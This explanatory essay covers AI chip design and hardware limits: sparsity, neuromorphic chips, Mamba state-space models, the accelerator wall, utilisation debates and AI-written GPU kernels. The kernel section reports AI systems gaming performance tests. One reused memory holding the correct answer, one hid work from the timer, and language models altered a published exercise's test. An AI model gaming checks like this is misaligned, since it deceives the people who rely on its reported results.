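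Hooker predicted in 2020 that new chips or kernels would soon correct the bias against sparsity, but progress has been slower. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight* (2026) presents what its developers call the first method to beat ordinary multiplication on GPUs with fast memory when about half the weights are zero. Gains are easier to get with far more zeros. Researchers at the Japanese company Sakana AI report in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) that they could make over 99% of the values in a transformer's feedforward layers zero with negligible loss, and that new kernels used this sparsity to increase speed and reduce energy use.

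A coarser kind of sparsity has become common. Some models divide many of their weights into sets, called experts, and use only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights per token. Each expert is made of full matrices, so the chip can skip most of the model without handling scattered zeros.

### Chips that compute with spikes

Brain-like, or neuromorphic, chips depart much further from matrix multiplication. Their artificial neurons communicate through brief signals called spikes. Each neuron keeps a running total, *V*, which leaks away over time and rises when spikes arrive:

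*V*<sub>*t*</sub> = β*V*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 if input *i* has just sent a spike and 0 otherwise, *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is that input's weight, and β sets the leak rate. When *V* reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Suppose the threshold is 1, β is 0.9 and one input with a weight of 0.4 spikes at every step. *V* rises from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so the neuron spikes at the third step.

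In a spiking neural network, a neuron either sends a spike or doesn't, so a neuromorphic chip adds a weight instead of multiplying by it. A neuron with no incoming spikes needs almost no energy, and the weights are stored next to the neurons that use them. A GPU gains little from these features because it handles the spikes as a table with scattered zeros, which it has to process again at every time step.

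Intel's Loihi 2 is one of the best-known research chips of this kind. In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million weights to run on it. The model did not need matrix multiplication, and Loihi 2's spikes can carry whole numbers other than one. It produced up to three times as many tokens a second with half the energy, compared with transformers on a small Nvidia GPU for portable devices. The result is respectable for an experimental chip, but the model was more than a thousand times smaller than the leading models.

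The advantage was far greater when Loihi 2 learned to recognise new objects from a few examples. In a test from late 2025, Elvin Hajizada and colleagues found that it learned 70 times as fast as the best alternative on a portable GPU and used 5,600 times less energy. For each example, the chip updated only the few relevant neurons, much like the local learning Hooker noticed in brains. However, another network had already extracted the features that the chip learned to sort.

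SpikingBrain, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is much larger, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion weights. Its developers adapted them from existing transformers in 2025. The smaller one began answering a 4-million-token prompt more than 100 times sooner than an ordinary transformer. But it ran on GPUs, and the speed came from a form of attention that needs less computation. The spikes left about 69% of the signals at zero, which would save energy only on a chip that can skip the zeros.

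IBM's brain-like TrueNorth chip of 2014 computed with spikes. Its successor, NorthPole, keeps the brain-like layout, with memory beside the arithmetic, but uses ordinary low-precision arithmetic instead of spikes. In 2025 IBM described a system of 288 NorthPole cards that ran a language model with 8 billion weights, produced about 360 tokens a second for each user, and used 30 kilowatts in total. This suggests that much of the benefit of brain-like chips comes from short distances between memory and arithmetic, which Cerebras and Taalas also exploit.

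Spiking neural networks have been difficult to train for reasons other than the hardware. Backpropagation relies on measuring how a small change in a weight would alter the output, but a small change usually leaves a neuron's firing exactly as it was. Researchers get round this by treating the firing threshold as gradual during training. They usually do this training on GPUs, even though spiking networks are meant to remove the need for them.

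### How state-space models came to suit GPUs

State-space models began with a similar handicap and overcame it. Like LSTMs, they read a text one token at a time and carry information forward in a summary called the state. Unlike the data that a transformer stores, the state stays the same size however long the text is. But reading in sequence leaves a GPU mostly idle during training.

The way round this depends on the form of the update. In the simplest case, each number *h* in the state changes by

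*h*<sub>*t*</sub> = *a*<sub>*t*</sub>*h*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *b*<sub>*t*</sub>

where *a*<sub>*t*</sub> determines how much to keep and *b*<sub>*t*</sub> is the new information. Suppose the first step halves *h* and adds 4, and the second halves it and adds 2. Together they multiply *h* by 0.25 and add 4, which is a single step of the same form. A GPU can therefore combine neighbouring steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and cover 1,024 steps in about 10 rounds. An LSTM applies a curved function to its signals at every step, so its steps do not combine like this.

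Albert Gu and Tri Dao used this method in Mamba, a model from December 2023. Mamba expands its input into a state 16 times larger, and writing every state to the GPU's main memory would have taken most of the running time. Their kernel kept the states on the chip and recalculated them when training needed them again. The kernel ran up to 40 times as fast as a standard version, but it still could not use the tensor cores.

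In 2024 Gu and Dao rewrote the calculation for Mamba-2. They divided the text into chunks, used matrix multiplications to calculate how the tokens within each chunk affect one another, and passed only the final state to the next chunk. This takes more arithmetic than going step by step, yet the main layer ran two to eight times as fast. Unstructured sparsity has the opposite effect, reducing the arithmetic but taking more time.

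To make this possible, Gu and Dao had to simplify the model. Different numbers in Mamba's state can fade at different rates, but in Mamba-2 a whole block of them shares one rate, which gives the model less control over what it remembers. The extra speed let them make the state at least eight times larger, and in their tests this more than made up for the lost control.

The form of the update also limits what models like Mamba can compute. William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal showed in 2024 that these models cannot track certain changing situations over arbitrarily long texts, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. One example is following five cups as someone repeatedly swaps them. An old-fashioned recurrent network can do this with a single layer. Transformers have the same weakness as Mamba, so both of the designs that suit GPUs lack an ability that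 the slower design has. In 2026 Gu, Dao and colleagues introduced Mamba-3, whose richer update restores some of this ability, and noted that earlier models had traded quality for efficiency.

A state of fixed size also loses details, such as the exact digits of a phone number many pages back. Developers therefore mix state-space layers with a few layers of ordinary attention. IBM's Granite 4.0 has about nine Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 also uses Mamba-2, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 uses a closely related design. State-space layers ran badly on GPUs at first, but they reached widely used models after several years' work by people who were unusually good at writing kernels.

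### Did matrix multiplication win on merit?

Critics of Hooker's argument can reply that neural networks won because they gave the best results. The computer scientist Richard Sutton has argued that methods which make good use of growing computing power win in the long run, and deep learning has used it better than any other method. Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind add, in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today, that if everyone uses the same type of hardware, each improvement in chips or software helps everyone and new ideas compete on more equal terms.

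The shared platform has been valuable. Mamba's developers did not have to design a chip, and anyone with a GPU could test their work. But the argument from results is partly circular, because researchers measured those results on hardware that favours matrix multiplication. Sutton's rule also does not specify which kind of computing power will grow.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg are not persuaded by the reply themselves, because nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence can be turned into matrix multiplications, even though researchers now routinely turn problems into that form. They would make successful chips more general instead of starting again with exotic ones. They cite the GPU as a precedent, since Nvidia had made its graphics chips programmable before AlexNet used them. They suggest that hardware has become too specialised if it cannot adapt to new approaches as they appear.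 Saphra and colleagues put more responsibility on researchers, who can develop algorithms for chips that do not exist yet and so give manufacturers a reason to build them.

It is hard to name a good idea that hardware is certainly holding back. Yazdanbakhsh suggested text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then improves it in several steps. This is an odd example because these models work on many tokens at once, which GPUs do well. In 2025, a diffusion model from the startup Inception Labs produced more than 1,000 tokens a second on an H100 GPU.

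Capsules, sparsity and state-space models suggest that the hardware lottery often changes an idea instead of eliminating it. Researchers look for a version that runs well on the chips, and that version may be nearly as good as the original. Ideas with no such version are at greater risk of being abandoned, and spiking networks may be among them.

### What would measure the effect

Hooker acknowledges that nobody can easily tell whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware. The suitable chip usually does not exist. An idea that runs slowly also attracts fewer people, who write fewer kernels and try fewer settings, so it looks worse for reasons unrelated to its quality. The known cases are also a biased sample, because historians remember neural networks for their eventual success, while an idea that has not yet succeeded may have left only a few forgotten papers.

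A good study would begin with a random sample of published proposals for new network designs and training methods, including abandoned ones. Researchers would train each at several sizes, with the same data and the same number of attempts to find good settings. They would then rank the results by quality for a given running time on a GPU, and again by quality for a given amount of energy on a simulated chip designed for each idea. An idea that ranked near the bottom on the GPU but near the top on its own chip would probably have been held back by existing hardware.

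The simulation would have to include data movement. Barham and Isard's capsule network would look excellent if the simulation counted only operations, but any chip has to move the network's votes between memory and arithmetic circuits. The range of network sizes also matters, because Yi Tay and colleagues found in 2022 that the best of ten network designs at one size was not always the best at another.

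Funders could measure the effect of software more directly with a randomised trial. They could give a team of kernel engineers, or good AI-written kernels, to half of the researchers with unusual ideas, then compare how far each group's ideas had spread a few years later.

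## How much further specialisation can go

A task gains most from specialised hardware when a specialised chip first replaces a general-purpose one. Later chips for the same task can only refine the design, unless factories supply more or better transistors. If designers have already made most of the possible refinements to AI chips, the supply of cheap computation behind recent progress in AI could level off.

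### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, measured how much of the improvement in specialised chips came from design and how much from manufacturing. They used the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to model what a chip can physically do, given its size, manufacturing process, clock speed and power limit. The power limit matters because a large modern chip would overheat if all its transistors worked at once. In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip made with 5-nanometre technology has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45-nanometre chip, but only about 300 times if its power is limited to 800 watts.

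Dividing a chip's total improvement by the improvement in its physical capability gives the part due to design, including better algorithms and software. For example, the best bitcoin-mining chips did almost 600 times as much work per square millimetre as the earliest ones. Their physical capability had risen about 300-fold, so design accounted for a factor of only two.

The forecasts in the table are for chips made with 5-nanometre technology, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff took to be the last generation.

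| Chips | Past gain in speed | Part due to design | Forecast further gain in speed | Forecast further gain in energy efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64 times | None for the fastest chips | 3–130 times | 1.2–14 times |
| GPUs running games | 13–16 times | 1.0–1.6 times | 1.4–2.5 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| FPGAs running image-recognition networks | 9–24 times | Up to 6 times | 2.1–3.4 times | 2.7–3.5 times |
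| Bitcoin-mining chips (per unit of area) | Almost 600 times | About 2 times | 2–20 times | 1.4–5 times |

Neural networks gained most from design because they were new and researchers were still finding better ways to run them. Bitcoin mining offered little room for better designs because, as an article for SIGARCH explains, a miner computes one fixed function by brute force, and there are few ways to lay out its circuits. The large gain came with the first mining chips. The best mining chips were about 600,000 times as good as a CPU and 600 times as good as the first ones, so the first ones must already have been about 1,000 times as good as the CPU.

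Fuchs and Wentzlaff also worked out why designers run out of options. A designer can simplify circuits, copy them to work in parallel, or build a unit for one particular step. Google's first TPU used all three methods, with 8-bit arithmetic, thousands of identical cells and a separate unit for the simple function at the end of each layer. But copies help only while there are independent calculations to share among them. The extreme version of a dedicated unit is a table that lists the answer to every possible input, and a table for adding two 32-bit numbers would need 2<sup>64</sup> entries, or about 18 billion billion.

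In simulations of specialised chips for 16 kinds of program, running copies of a circuit in parallel contributed most of the speed gains, and better transistors contributed most of the energy savings. Both depend on manufacturing, because each extra copy needs more transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff therefore expected the gains from specialised chips to run out soon after transistors stopped improving.

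The forecasts extend a trend fitted to the best chips of each type to what a 5-nanometre chip could physically do. The speed forecasts are based on the largest chip size in use for each type, and the energy efficiency forecasts on the smallest. The higher figure in each range assumes that performance keeps rising in proportion to physical capability. The lower one assumes that performance rises with the logarithm of capability, so that each doubling of capability adds the same amount. For video decoders the two figures differ by a factor of about 40, which makes that forecast almost useless.

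### What happened after 5 nanometres

The assumption about the last generation was wrong, as factories went on to 3 nanometres and then 2. Chipmakers also got round the limit on the size of a single piece of silicon by joining two large pieces in one package, as Nvidia does in its B200 and Rubin GPUs.

A simplified version of Fuchs and Wentzlaff's method works on Nvidia's data-centre AI chips, which they did not study. The V100 of 2017 had 21 billion transistors and Rubin has 336 billion, 16 times as many. At 16-bit precision, Rubin multiplies matrices 32 times as fast, so each transistor delivers only twice as much as it did nine years earlier. Part of that doubling comes from a faster clock, which Fuchs and Wentzlaff would have counted as a physical improvement. Most of the gain at a fixed precision therefore came from having more transistors, which supports their main finding.

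The result is different with 4-bit numbers, where Rubin's 280-fold lead over the V100 comes to about 18-fold per transistor. Programs that tolerate 4-bit numbers do gain from this change in design, but there are hardly any bits left to remove.

The forecasts for energy efficiency look too low for AI. The forecast for neural networks was a gain of at most 3.5 times. Nvidia's B200, made with a version of the 5-nanometre technology the forecasts covered, is five times as efficient as the V100. It can draw up to 1,200 watts, compared with 300 for the V100, but its peak 16-bit speed is 20 times as high. However, that forecast was for FPGAs, and peak speeds overstate the performance of a chip whose memory cannot keep up.

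### Dettmers's case for a limit

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI known for work on low-precision arithmetic, made a broader argument in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), starting from the premise that computation is physical. To do anything useful, a chip has to bring information from distant places to one spot and combine it there. Smaller transistors reduce the resources needed to combine information, but the resources needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. A large on-chip memory is slower than a small one made with the same technology because its contents are further away. According to Dettmers, a manufacturer could easily build a chip that did 10 billion billion operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data.

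Dettmers then argues that steady progress in any field needs exponentially growing resources. Suppose each equal step in a model's ability takes ten times as much computation as the one before. If better chips make computation ten times cheaper between steps, each step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the third step costs 100 times as much as the first.

Dettmers argued that chips have stopped improving. In this account, GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and the later gains came from features that a manufacturer can add only once: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips beside the processor), a unit for moving data, then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers expected improvements in linking the chips in a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027, and considered the transformer so close to the physical optimum that a new architecture would not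 help much either. Dettmers concluded that scaling had one or perhaps two years left, and that an AI system clever enough to improve itself would run into the same limits.

The point about moving data is well established, and *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* also reports that memory usually takes up most of a specialised chip's area and power. The dates are less convincing, because the V100 already had 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores and high-bandwidth memory in 2017, before the supposed peak. A long run of one-off improvements can also look much like steady progress from the outside. Someone could have described the GPU's earlier history as a run of one-off improvements too, but could not have predicted from that when the improvements would stop.

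Dettmers also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do everything people do, including physical work, and doubts that robots can gather enough data to learn such work. A language model that handles unfamiliar tasks on a computer would not qualify, although it would have a good deal of general machine intelligence. Even if robotics is as hard as Dettmers thinks, that is little evidence about the limits of chips.

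### Utilisation and Dan Fu's reply

Dan Fu, who leads work on kernels at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later that AI developers were wasting most of their hardware (summarised in Together AI's *Research POV*, 2025). Large training runs often reached only about 20% utilisation, and inference was often below 10%.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from late 2024, shows how to work out such a figure. The model uses 37 billion weights for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, three times as many as running the model. The total is

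6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million GPU-hours for this stage, or 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each chip did about 343 trillion useful operations a second. Its GPUs, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, could do at most 1,979 trillion a second with 8-bit numbers. Utilisation was therefore about 17%, or slightly more if the count includes the comparisons between tokens.

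The same run's utilisation is 35% when measured against the chip's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second. DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, so the 17% measured against the 8-bit peak is fairer, but a chipmaker can lower everyone's measured utilisation just by adding a faster low-precision mode. Low utilisation is therefore partly due to unused capacity and partly due to an advertised peak that was never achievable.

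If training uses 20% of the hardware's peak compute, reaching 40% would double its speed, and perfect software could make it at most five times faster. Fu's hope for another tenfold improvement therefore also relies on changes such as 4-bit training, a feature Dettmers considers exhausted.

The low figures for inference support Dettmers more than Fu. Rubin needs about 1,600 operations per byte to reach its peak. A byte holds two 4-bit weights, and each weight takes two operations per token, so a model writing for one user does four operations per byte and uses 0.25% of the peak. With 64 users at once, the figure rises to 16%, before counting the stored text the chip must fetch separately for each user. Better code for the same model cannot remove this limit.

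Software can still reduce other delays. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describe TileRT, a system that runs all the steps of generating a token as one continuous kernel, instead of many kernels that start one after another. On a single server of B200 GPUs, it produced up to 500 tokens a second for one user with a 744-billion-weight model, about a threefold improvement. The articles also note that each GPU generation can fetch two to three times as much data per second as the last, but that the wait for the first piece has not shortened.

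Fu also argued that finished models lag behind the hardware. The models people used in late 2025 had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had not yet produced finished models. If Fu is right, progress in 2026 would be a better test of those chips than anything available when Dettmers wrote.

### Computing capacity in 2026

The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, during the rush after ChatGPT's release, it had grown about sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and customers may have been waiting for Nvidia's Rubin chips, which did not yet appear in the company's sales figures.

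These estimates do not refute Dettmers, because a buyer can get more computing power by buying more chips as well as better ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the chipmaker Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore only roughly 20% more powerful, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips. If chips stopped improving altogether, spending would have to be nearly 100 times as high after five years for computing power to keep growing 2.5 times a year, which nobody could sustain for long.

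But arithmetic speed is a poor measure of what AI agents need. An agent works in many short steps, and at each one the model needs its stored record of everything so far. SemiAnalysis, which tests chips on agents' work, points out that the system has to keep these records in several kinds of memory, pass them between chips and send each request to wherever its record is. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore proposes an index that counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed.

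Li reported in November that, by this index, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The difference, a factor of about 1.8, came largely from newer chips that were better at storing and moving data. Data movement, which Dettmers had identified as the main obstacle, improved faster than arithmetic. Li expects the pace to slow, though, and these figures cover only one year.

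Chipmakers report larger gains in their own comparisons. Nvidia says Rubin produces up to 30 times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor, the GB300, on recorded coding sessions at 160 tokens a second per user. The ratio is so high partly because that speed is probably close to the most the GB300 can deliver to one user. Nvidia also puts the GB300's cost per token at as little as a tenth of the H200's, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in performance per cost around 2018. Some of that saving, however, comes from linking 72 GPUs in one rack instead of eight in a server, and Dettmers expected such gains to continue until 2026 or 2027.

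Designers can also still divide the work among different kinds of hardware. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents' tasks differ so much in their need for arithmetic, memory speed and memory size that no single chip suits them all. A data centre could use different chips, memories and networks for different jobs. This would further specialise the whole system instead of one circuit. OpenAI rejected a simple version of this approach for Jalapeño because the mix of jobs keeps changing.

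The supply of high-bandwidth memory may be a tighter limit than chip design. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used forecasts of that supply through 2027 to estimate how many AI chips manufacturers can build. Those chips could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Even so, Epoch AI warned in 2026 that computing power for agents' long tasks would likely run short, which would raise the price of the best models. It also expected small, cheap models to catch up quickly with the current best.

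Models kept improving after Google's Gemini model of late 2025, which Dettmers had suggested might mark a plateau. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many tests, compared with 169 for the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that this score was above the trend for reasoning models, and that the trend has been steeper since late 2024.

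The suggestion of a plateau was therefore wrong for 2026, though the two years that Dettmers allowed for scaling do not end until December 2027. Fu's claim about lagging models fits the year better, but an index score cannot separate progress due to new chips from progress due to better training. Dettmers's argument about cost is the most likely to hold. Such costs would limit how fast models improve and how many people can run them, but would not remove the general abilities that models already have. The argument also gives no reason to think that broadening those abilities requires much more hardware, since better training methods can also broaden them.

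### Kernels written by AI

Utilisation depends heavily on kernels, and until recently only a few specialists could write fast ones. AI systems now do much of this work in a loop. The system receives a slow but correct program, writes a kernel to replace it, compiles the kernel and compares the two outputs on test data. If they match, it measures the speed. The model then receives the error messages and timings and tries again, often hundreds of times.

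Programs are commonly improved by merging steps. Suppose a program multiplies two matrices, adds a constant to each entry of the result, then replaces negative entries with zero. If each step has a separate kernel, a result of 4,096 by 4,096 entries travels between the chip and its memory five times, because the first kernel writes it and the other two each read it and write it back, whereas a single merged kernel only writes it once.

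KernelBench, a test that Anne Ouyang, Simon Guo and colleagues at Stanford introduced in February 2025, has 250 such tasks, from single operations to complete neural networks. A kernel succeeds if its output is correct and it runs faster than PyTorch. The best models at the time managed this in fewer than 20% of tasks on the first attempt. A year later, ByteDance's CUDA Agent wrote kernels that ran faster than code from PyTorch's automatic compiler, a harder baseline, in at least 90% of the tasks at each difficulty level.

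Some of the early results were badly wrong. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outsiders found that one of those reported as fastest was about three times slower than the original. The system had produced code that reused memory in which the test had left the correct answer. In another project, CUDA-L1, 82 of the 250 kernels moved their work to a queue that the timer did not measure, which produced an apparent 18-fold speed-up. After the developers closed the loophole, the average speed-up was 3.1 and the median 1.4, so a few very large gains accounted for much of the average.

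Weak baselines are harder to spot than cheating. In May 2025, researchers at Stanford published AI-written kernels that ran a standard convolution 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch in 32-bit arithmetic. Few developers use 32-bit arithmetic for large models, and engineers have put little effort into speeding it up on recent chips. At 16 bits, which matters far more, the AI-written matrix multiplication reached 52% of PyTorch's speed and the attention kernel reached 9%.

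Measurements against code in daily use are more informative. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from May 2025, sped up an important matrix multiplication kernel for Gemini by 23% on average, beating settings that Google's engineers had chosen. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time. A 1% saving is worth a lot of money to a company with Google's computing bill, but it is much smaller than the headline figures on KernelBench.

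### Moving to an unfamiliar chip

Most of these systems wrote code for Nvidia GPUs, and models' training data includes many examples of such code. *MultiKernelBench*, a benchmark from July 2025, set the same tasks for Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Huawei's AI chips, and the models did much worse on the chips with less example code in their training data.

Developers can make up for some of this by giving the model a chip's documentation. Meta did this with KernelEvolve, a system it described in December 2025 that writes kernels for GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and for Meta's own accelerator. The accelerator's details are not public, so they could not have been in a model's training data. KernelEvolve produced correct versions of 160 PyTorch operations on all three platforms and cut the time to develop a kernel from weeks to hours.

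Anthropic used to ask applicants for its performance engineering jobs to speed up a program for an imaginary accelerator, simulated in software. It also tested its models on the exercise, and withdrew it in January 2026 because Claude Opus 4.5 had become too good at it. In two hours, the best applicants had got the program down to about 1,790 clock cycles, and the model reached 1,579. People with unlimited time still did better than the model. When Anthropic published the exercise, every entry below 1,300 cycles on the first day was invalid because a language model had altered the test.

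OpenAI's use of Codex on Jalapeño is the strongest case so far, because the chip was new and some of Codex's kernels beat those written by human experts. But OpenAI also employed the chip's designers. A small laboratory that buys an unusual chip may have only an incomplete manual and a buggy compiler.

Now that AI helps write kernels, testing them takes up a larger share of the work. If moving a model to a new chip takes 100 kernels and a specialist needs ten working days for each, the job takes 1,000 working days, or about four years of one person's time. If AI reduces the writing to one day per kernel but a person still needs two days to test each one, the job takes 300 days. The total time falls by 70%, although the writing is ten times faster. Testing has to be thorough because a kernel that works for the sizes and values tested can fail for others, and a small error can spoil a training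 run weeks later.

Savings of this size make it much easier to switch between chips that do similar arithmetic, such as GPUs, TPUs and Trainium. They also help researchers whose ideas lost the hardware lottery for lack of software, but they help less with ideas that inherently move a lot of data, such as capsule networks.
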